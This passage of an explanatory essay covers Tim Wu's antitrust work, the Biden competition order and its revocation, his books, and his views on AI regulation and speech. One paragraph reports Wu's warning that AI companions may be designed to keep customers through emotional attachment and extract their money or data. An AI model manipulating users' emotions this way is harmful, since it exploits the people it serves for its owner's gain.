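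### Hearing aids, non-competes and chargers

Over-the-counter hearing aids are probably the order's clearest success. Americans generally had to buy hearing aids through a specialist, and a few companies dominated the market. A pair might cost $3,000, although Wu roughly estimated that its components cost about $500. He saw the same opportunity as with the telephone jack, since selling hearing aids without an appointment might bring in electronics companies that had never made medical equipment.

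Congress had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2017 to create an over-the-counter category for hearing aids, but the agency missed its deadline for proposing a rule. Biden's order gave the health department, which includes the FDA, another 120 days. The FDA proposed the rule in October 2021 and finished it in August 2022, and sales began that October. Adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can now buy hearing aids without an exam or a prescription, though people with severe hearing loss still need a prescription. Wu told his Chicago audience that he hoped a company like Apple would enter the market, and in September 2024 the FDA authorised software that lets Apple's AirPods Pro 2, which then cost $249, work as hearing aids. Wu acknowledges that the effort started under Obama, so the 2021 order's main contribution was getting an overdue rule finished.

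The FTC proposed the non-compete rule on 5 January 2023, the day after Wu left the White House, and estimated that non-compete clauses bound about 30 million workers. In April 2024 it voted 3–2 to ban nearly all of them. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban that August, before it took effect. The judge held that the short general clause the FTC had relied on in its founding statute did not let it write binding rules about competition. In September 2025, under President Trump's appointees, the agency dropped its appeal.

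The FDA's hearing aid rule had much stronger legal support than the FTC's rule on non-compete clauses, because Congress had specifically told the FDA to write its rule but had never told the FTC to do anything about non-competes. Biden's encouragement could not make up for the lack of instruction from Congress. Wu still thinks rules suit non-compete clauses better than lawsuits do, because proving harm one contract at a time would take so long.

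The Biden administration required the electric car chargers it paid for to serve any make of car, and Wu's circle thought of this rule as net neutrality for charging. The money for the chargers came from the infrastructure law that Congress passed in November 2021. Biden's order does not mention chargers, although McCabe also credits it with opening up charging networks. In 2023, Wu doubted that Tesla had kept its promise to open its own network. Tesla has since opened much of the network to other makes.

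The White House had less success with Congress. Wu and Biden supported a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it. Wu also regretted that Congress had missed what he called a "golden opportunity" to pass a privacy law, and said he had become ten times more cynical about Congress. His Chicago interviewer, Binyamin Appelbaum of the *New York Times*, told him that Biden had nominated no judges with discernible antitrust experience. Wu remembered at least one, but conceded that the administration had not matched Reagan's record.

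### The revocation

Wu hoped that the order would outlast Biden, both as a statement of principle and as a model for other presidents. Trump revoked it on 13 August 2025 in a single sentence of the White House's *Executive Order 14337* (2025), without giving a reason. Foley & Lardner's *Takeaways From President Trump's Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition* describes the change as a return to enforcing the law case by case instead of directing competition policy from the top.

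The Competition Council lost its legal basis because it had existed only under the order. Wu had raised this concern in 2023, saying that the council had been "sort of thrown together" and that the White House needed a more permanent competition office. The revocation did not repeal any rules, including the hearing aid rule, because agencies had issued them under powers from Congress. The stricter merger guidelines that Khan and Kanter issued in December 2023, after Biden's order had encouraged a review, also survived at first. Trump's FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that they would stay in force.

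### Should a president set antitrust policy?

In *President Biden's Executive Order on Competition* (2022), the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp thought the order was much less radical than its reputation. Biden did not propose breaking up any companies, and he did not object to big companies as such or to low prices that hurt small businesses. Hovenkamp called the order a "significant corrective" to decades of bias against enforcement. He worried that the FTC might go too far, because "unfair" competition is a vague term that officials have sometimes used to protect small firms from more efficient rivals. He also thought Biden had cited the wrong evidence. He argued that Census figures on market concentration are close to useless for antitrust, but that the gap between prices and costs has widened since the 1980s, which supports much the same conclusion.

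Hovenkamp wrote that the order refers to political power only in one quotation from the Supreme Court. He seems to have missed the order's opening sentence, which lists "democratic accountability" among the things that excessive concentration threatens. That sentence fits Wu's view that democracy belongs in the preamble.

Other critics thought the administration had achieved too little. Moss (2026), in *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement*, argues that its departure from the consumer welfare standard and its expansive legal theories brought limited success in court. This criticism applies more to Khan and Kanter, who brought the cases, than to Wu. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, is more sympathetic. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Bill Kovacic on Political Interference, Institutional Decay*, he says that Biden's officials changed the debate but ran out of time, while Ronald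 Reagan and George H. W. Bush had twelve years to change the agencies and appoint judges.

Wu said he was proudest of having "reestablished a presidential role" in competition policy. In *The President's role in antitrust policy*, Wu (2023) defends that role by drawing on history, especially the presidencies of Theodore Roosevelt, Franklin Roosevelt and Reagan. He argues that Franklin Roosevelt saw antitrust as a democratic check on private power. Wu also defended the role in Chicago, arguing that people who think their government cannot stand up to large corporations may lose faith in voting and turn to a strongman.

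Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, replied that politicians would micromanage the market. Heather (2023) accused Wu of wanting presidents to approve or block mergers and even to order companies dissolved. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's statement to a Chicago audience two months earlier that the president should "obviously" stay out of individual cases. Heather's point about stability was better, because companies cannot plan if each new president changes what is legal.

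Wu's history of antitrust includes many warnings about political interference. In 1904 Theodore Roosevelt's opponent accused him of using the threat of antitrust cases to raise campaign money, and Richard Nixon ordered his Justice Department to settle a major case. Setting antitrust policy is different from interfering in individual cases, but a person who does the first can also do the second.

Trump has shown how much depends on the president's restraint. In March 2025 he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct. Koenig (2026), in *Trump's Melding Of Politics, Antitrust Hard To Roll Back*, reports that Trump's antitrust enforcers have targeted diversity programmes, environmental initiatives and efforts against misinformation. Biden's ban on discussing enforcement cases would not have prevented this, since it applied only to the Competition Council,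 and Trump revoked it with the rest of the order.

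## What do Wu's books argue, and what has he said about AI?

Wu's five books are mostly about companies that stand between people and something they want to reach, such as a website, a film or a customer. The first is about how governments use these companies, and the later ones are about how the companies use their position for their own benefit. In a review excerpted by Penguin Random House, Jennifer Szalai of the *New York Times* suggests reading *The Master Switch*, *The Attention Merchants* and *The Age of Extraction* as a trilogy. *The Curse of Bigness* is a short book arguing for stronger antitrust.

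### Who Controls the Internet? (2006)

In the 1990s many writers expected the internet to escape national law, since a website could serve a country from anywhere in the world. Wu and his co-author Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued that governments were still firmly in control. A government can put pressure on companies within its reach, such as internet providers and search engines, so it seldom needs to catch the foreigner who posted something illegal. A foreign publisher cannot easily avoid these companies because its readers depend on them too.

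Their best-known case began in 2000, when a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbids. Yahoo said this was technically impossible, but experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and the company was already showing them French advertisements. Yahoo also had assets in France that the court could seize. In January 2001 it banned the items from its auctions altogether. Goldsmith and Wu thought the internet needed governments to deal with problems like fraud, but they also described how China was using the same methods for political censorship.

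### The Master Switch (2010)

Wu's second book is a history of the telephone, radio, film and television in the United States. Each industry began with amateurs and small companies. Then a single firm or a cartel took control and kept outsiders out until a new invention or the government opened the industry again. Wu calls this pattern "the Cycle" and expected the internet to follow it.

One of Wu's examples is the answering machine. In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, built one that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T stopped the research and kept it secret because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. Wu concludes that a monopolist can fund brilliant research and still suppress whatever threatens its main business. He also uses this argument to answer Posner's confidence in technological change.

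Wu proposed a "Separations Principle" to break the Cycle, which would keep content makers, network owners and device makers separate from one another. The principle goes further than net neutrality, which governs only how a network owner treats traffic. It would also have stopped Comcast's 2011 takeover of NBC's parent company.

Woolley (2010) replied in *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu*, a review for *Fortune*, that digital technology had already broken the Cycle. Wu had described a new age of power for the regional phone companies after 1996, when Congress let them sell long-distance calls. But by 2000 the two largest, SBC (now AT&T) and Verizon, had won only 5% of that $109 billion market, and within ten years the market had lost half its revenue. Their local phone business had shrunk every year since 2000. Apple and Google had freed customers from the phone companies' control over mobile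 software. Woolley asked why the government should step in when open networks were spreading by themselves.

He was right about telephone calls. But AT&T and Verizon went on to dominate mobile service, and Woolley's most hopeful example now supports Wu's argument. Apple decides which apps iPhone owners can get from its store and has charged developers up to 30% of what customers spend in those apps. In 2024 the Justice Department sued Apple, accusing it of monopolising smartphones.

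### The Attention Merchants (2016)

A company can have power over people by holding their attention, even if it doesn't own a network. Wu traces the business of gathering attention and reselling it to Benjamin Day, who founded the *New York Sun* in 1833. Day charged a penny when other New York papers cost six cents. A penny didn't cover the cost of producing a copy, so he made his profit by selling advertisers access to his readers. He drew readers with crime reports and, in 1835, a hoax about life on the moon. Wu follows the same business through war propaganda, radio and television to Google and Facebook. The public revolts from time to time, and the industry finds new hours of the day and new parts of the home to fill.

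In an interview with Lichtenberg (2025), *Why the economy has that 'weird feeling of something you like getting worse'*, Wu said that companies harvest attention "at a very low price". This claim is hard to prove because people get something in return and nobody knows what a fair price would be. Antitrust courts can also easily miss this kind of harm when they look for higher prices, since the service is free. Wu thought parents had become more wary of these products. He added that chatbots were catching on in much the same way, though without advertising for now. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026.

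### The Curse of Bigness (2018)

Wu took the title of his next book, *The Curse of Bigness*, from Louis Brandeis, who thought that concentrated economic power threatened self-government as well as customers' finances. Before he joined the Supreme Court, Brandeis spent years fighting the New Haven Railroad, which the banker J. P. Morgan was using to buy up New England's railways, trolley lines and steamships. Brandeis studied its accounts and warned that the company was unsound. It stopped paying dividends in 1913, and the government then forced it to give up many of its purchases. Wu uses the case to show that a monopoly can be badly run as well as dangerous. He also argues that concentrated industry in Germany helped Hitler to consolidate power. Wu wanted the government to block more mergers and to break up companies again, starting by separating Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp.

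Defenders of the consumer welfare standard, including Hovenkamp, object that customers pay for the protection of small firms. Brandeis, for example, wanted manufacturers to be free to set minimum retail prices so that small shops could survive against discounters, even though shoppers would have paid more. Wu answers that courts should protect the competitive process, a much milder test than his title suggests because it does not require them to punish size or save any particular shop.

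### The Age of Extraction (2025)

In his latest book, Wu asks why platforms that helped so many small businesses get started now take so much of their income. He begins with the marketplaces of ancient Greece and China. According to Kim (2026) in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction*, Wu thinks a successful platform matches people who want to trade, gives them reasons to trust each other, lets small businesses operate and encourages innovation. At this stage the platform gains by making others richer.

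The change comes when leaving the platform becomes too difficult for its users. Wu told Cox (2025), in *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, that extraction means having the power to take more than people would pay in a competitive market. It need not involve force. A customer who would have to type in a card number and open a new account elsewhere often stays, and a seller has to stay where the customers are.

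Amazon is his main case. According to Washington Monthly (2025), Amazon took about 19% of its independent sellers' revenue in 2014. It kept shoppers loyal with subsidies, bought potential rivals, raised its fees and filled the top of its search results with paid placements. By 2023 it was taking more than 50%, and in 2024 sellers spent over $56 billion to make their products visible. Such estimates usually include what sellers pay Amazon for storage and delivery, so not all of the increase is extraction in Wu's sense. But sellers used to appear in searches for their own products for free, and those who must now buy advertising to do so are paying a new charge.

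Wu finds the same method outside technology. Private equity firms buy specialist medical practices, offering to handle the doctors' paperwork, and then raise patients' bills. Invitation Homes, which owns thousands of rental houses, bought heavily in particular cities and then raised rents and added fees. Wu considers even online influencers, who look like the winners, "a laboring class" on a treadmill.

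He then argues that monopoly leads to extraction, which creates a few winners and many losers. In his account, the losers become resentful, democratic government fails to help them or seems to side with the winners, and a strongman takes over. Wu calls this "the real road to serfdom", a jab at the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought state planning led to serfdom.

Kainoa Lowman, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, largely agrees with Wu's politics but thinks he supports them poorly. The book leaves out Google's cut of online advertising and Uber's share of fares, which would have shown that extraction goes well beyond Amazon. It also offers little evidence that monopoly is a major cause of inequality, although economists have linked a shortage of competing employers to lower wages. Without that evidence, the five steps describe something that could happen, but the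 reader cannot tell how much of today's politics they explain. Wu concedes that technology platforms are only part of the story.

Wu thinks AI is heading towards strengthening the platforms rather than unseating them. The large companies are buying or controlling the talent, data and computing that AI needs. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, Amazon has backed Anthropic, and Google and Meta build their own models, which they can offer to their billions of existing users. Wu also expects companies to use emotional attachment to keep customers from leaving. He told Cox that there was "something dark" about designing an AI friend or lover to extract money or data, and that laws against emotional manipulation by AI might eventually be necessary.

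Wu does not think that taxing the winners and compensating the losers would be enough, because the power to extract would remain. He proposes several ways to limit it:

- Antitrust enforcement, including break-ups. Wu warns against accepting too early that a platform is a natural monopoly, a business that one company can run more cheaply than several.
- Neutrality rules like those for railways and telephone companies, so that Amazon, for example, could not favour its own products over those of its sellers.
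- Price caps of the kind that regulators set for utilities. Europe already caps the fees that shops pay on card transactions.
- Limits on lines of business, which would keep a platform from using its existing monopoly to take over a new market such as AI. The United States did this to AT&T in 1956, when a settlement kept the company out of the computer business.
- More bargaining power for workers and for people who own valuable information, though Wu sees limits to this.

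He told Lichtenberg that he was not a socialist and wanted to return capitalism to "what it can be". His model is the National Football League, which caps what teams spend on players and gives the worst teams first choice of new ones. Teams still compete hard, but a team from a rich city cannot win the championship just by outspending the others.

Eby (2026), in *Is Antitrust Enough?*, an essay for *The Nation*, accepts that Wu's measures may be necessary but doubts that they are enough. He argues that Wu treats the platforms' power as the result of regulators' neglect, which more active regulators could correct. Eby thinks it comes from the platforms' close ties to Wall Street and the government's dependence on them. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, also pull digital markets towards a single winner.

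Wu himself has supplied some of the evidence for this. He told Lichtenberg that Big Tech's political influence helped make it impossible to get a vote in Congress on anything while he was in the White House. Most of his remedies need either new laws or judges willing to order break-ups. As far as he has an answer, it comes from history. He told Cox that the Progressive Era and the New Deal also began when private power seemed out of control and the public had had enough. Those precedents show that reform is possible, but not how to get a bill past a Congress that the platforms influence.

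### Is software's output free speech?

Wu's main concern about AI is concentrated private power. He also worries about institutions that leave decisions about people's lives to software. He has said little about loss of control as AI safety researchers usually mean it, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. His few comments on that risk are sceptical.

Wu wrote his first long article on the subject, *Machine Speech* (2013), because Google and other companies had begun to argue in court that the First Amendment, which stops the US government from restricting free speech, protected what their programs produced. If that were true of all software, much ordinary regulation would become unconstitutional. Wu points out that a car alarm uses an algorithm to decide when to send a message that everyone understands, yet nobody thinks the Constitution protects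 it.

He argues that courts already exclude mainly functional communication from First Amendment protection, though they rarely say so. They do not treat a telephone company as the speaker of its customers' calls, and they treat a navigational chart as a tool, more like a compass than a book. He concludes that software should get protection of its own if it conveys its maker's ideas, as a video game does, but not if it carries other people's messages or performs a task for the user. The First Amendment would still apply in both cases if a government set out to censor.

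Search engines are a harder case. In a paper for Google, Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk compared the company's ranking of web pages to a newspaper's choice of stories. Wu replied that a newspaper adopts its articles as its own, while Google only points to other people's pages and denies legal responsibility for them. But he insisted that users would still have rights of their own if a government ordered Google to hide a page. He had reason to, since he and Goldsmith had shown how often governments censor through search engines.

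Wu's test for programs that give advice is the most relevant to today's chatbots. Under it, a program that recommends restaurants by repeating the user's own tastes is a tool, but one that passes on its programmer's snobbish preference for French cooking is probably speech. The test does not settle the case of a chatbot, which can do both in one conversation and whose developers shape its opinions through training without choosing each sentence.

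Another law professor, Stuart Benjamin, thought that software was speech whenever someone used it to send a substantive message that others could recognise. The Knight First Amendment Institute says he predicted that courts would extend protection to AI. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) complain that the many scholars who doubt whether software output is speech have not offered a workable way to tell which output qualifies. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* says the courts have not settled the question, and reports that Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam think the First Amendment covers algorithms that select or generate content.

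The Supreme Court came close to the issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case on Florida and Texas laws restricting social media companies' removal of posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the companies' choices about what to show are protected, including those made through algorithms. Wu complained in the *New York Times* that the Court had wrongly equated algorithms with human editors and that the First Amendment was "spinning out of control". Jacob Sullum, in Reason's *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'* (2024), answered that people write the algorithms, and that a government free to judge the value of speech would soon silence the dissenters Wu wants to protect. Sullum's warning counts against Wu's broader complaints about the Court, but less against the 2013 article, whose argument depends on what a program does, not on whether its message is worth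 hearing. Kagan also left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected, a distinction close to the one Wu had drawn.

### Should software replace judges?

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), Wu moved from the question of what software may say to which decisions it should make. Platforms were already using software to remove millions of forbidden posts, and some American courts were using it to help set bail and sentences. Wu predicted that people and software would share such work, with software handling routine cases and people handling the hard ones. He wrote that designers should aim for something like an aircraft's autopilot rather than a self-driving car.

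A case can be hard in several ways. Software may miss the context, as when someone jokes about killing her husband. Two principles may conflict, or following a rule exactly may produce an absurd result, as when Facebook took down famous paintings for nudity. Some decisions, such as a death sentence, matter too much to leave to a machine even if it is more accurate than a jury. Wu also relied on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, who found that people accept losing a case more readily when they feel someone has listened to them.

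He therefore thought that American courts were wrong to start by using software for bail and sentencing, which call for human judgment. He thought software could instead take over routine motions and give judges more time. In an interview with Fitch, he imagined the alternative as constant surveillance combined with software that detects and punishes littering or tax evasion without human involvement.

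Wu called Facebook and its rivals some of the most comprehensive censorship machines ever built, and he warned that a human reviewer could become a token presence who makes an unjust system look fair. Olivier Sylvain's reply, *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, makes him sound more content than he was by taking him to believe that the eclipse of traditional adjudication on social media is inevitable and just as well. Wu suggested borrowing from the Supreme Court, which chooses the few appeals it will hear, but he did not say whether people or software should decide which cases are hard.

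Wu wrote in 2019 that software could follow rules and copy patterns "but that's about it". That is out of date, since language models can now write long, reasoned explanations of legal decisions. His argument about fairness holds up better because it depends on what people will accept from a machine.

### Regulating AI

Wu left the White House in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and was soon advising officials on how to regulate AI. He set out his views in a *Washington Post* interview that Data Center Knowledge republished. OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to run large models. Wu called licensing "the death of competition in most places", because small companies would struggle with the cost. He opposed a new AI agency for a similar reason. He wanted AI systems to identify themselves without being asked, companies to pay people whose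 work they use for training, and open-source models to receive public funding.

He also called for a "robot penal code". Many crimes depend on a person's intent or recklessness, so an AI system might do something harmful that no existing law covers. This is the closest he comes to discussing AI systems that act on their own, but his concern was gaps in the criminal law, not how to keep a powerful system under control.

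That November, in a *New York Times* essay reprinted by the Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023), he argued that governments should respond to actual harm, such as faked nude images or the jailing of Nijeer Parks for ten days after a facial recognition error. He wrote that mass unemployment and a superintelligence that exterminates humanity were still speculation. Lawmakers who regulate too early can also pick the wrong target. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape, a format hardly anyone went on to use. Wu suggested that large language models might likewise end up as the "Hula Hoop of the AI age", which now looks very unlikely.

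Waiting for harm works for fraud, because the government can learn from the first cases and protect everyone else, but it works badly for a disaster that could not be undone. Wu partly allowed for this, saying the White House was "not wrong" to want standard tests and independent oversight of catastrophic risk. But he did not say who should do the testing or what should happen to a model that failed. He has also published little on how AI companies should control their own systems.

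### The AI race

Wu returned to the subject in the Financial Times on 13 December 2025 with *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025). *Can AI Success Cost the U.S. Its Edge?* (Wu, 2026), which has the same opening, appeared in a Manhattan neighbourhood paper the next month. In it, Wu argues that the United States has bet almost everything on AI while China has invested more broadly. American technology companies had spent more than $350 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, against roughly $100 billion in China. But China had put an estimated $940 billion into clean energy in 2024, and it made 70% of the world's electric cars and over 75% of its batteries.

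He compares the American effort to the building of medieval cathedrals, which mixed pride, economics and sincere faith, and which ruined cities such as Beauvais. Here the faith is that AI will reach human-level ability and then improve itself very rapidly. Wu allows that the believers may be right, but he points out that progress in most technologies slows after an early burst, and says nobody knows where AI is on that curve. AI was still improving quickly in 2026. American companies have since announced spending plans for 2026 well above the roughly $400 billion he cited.

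This essay also centres on concentrated power. Wu thinks a few companies make most of the spending decisions, which encourages groupthink, and that the stock market has rewarded them instead of acting as a check. They also use the supposed race with China to argue against antitrust enforcement. In 2023 he worried that fear of AI would lead to rules that protected the largest companies. In this essay he worries that fear of China will spare them from rules altogether. He calls the fear that AI in the wrong hands could cause human extinction "apocryphal". He also suggests, more cynically, that the companies are spending to stop AI start-ups from displacing them, which he calls an investment in "corporate immortality".

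Jason Furman, Obama's former chief economist, sees the market differently. In *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, he argues that the companies compete fiercely, that customers can easily switch and that costs have fallen steeply. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI is already a monopoly. It is weaker evidence against Wu's fear that the old platforms will end up in control, because Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in two of Furman's main examples, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns the third, Gemini.
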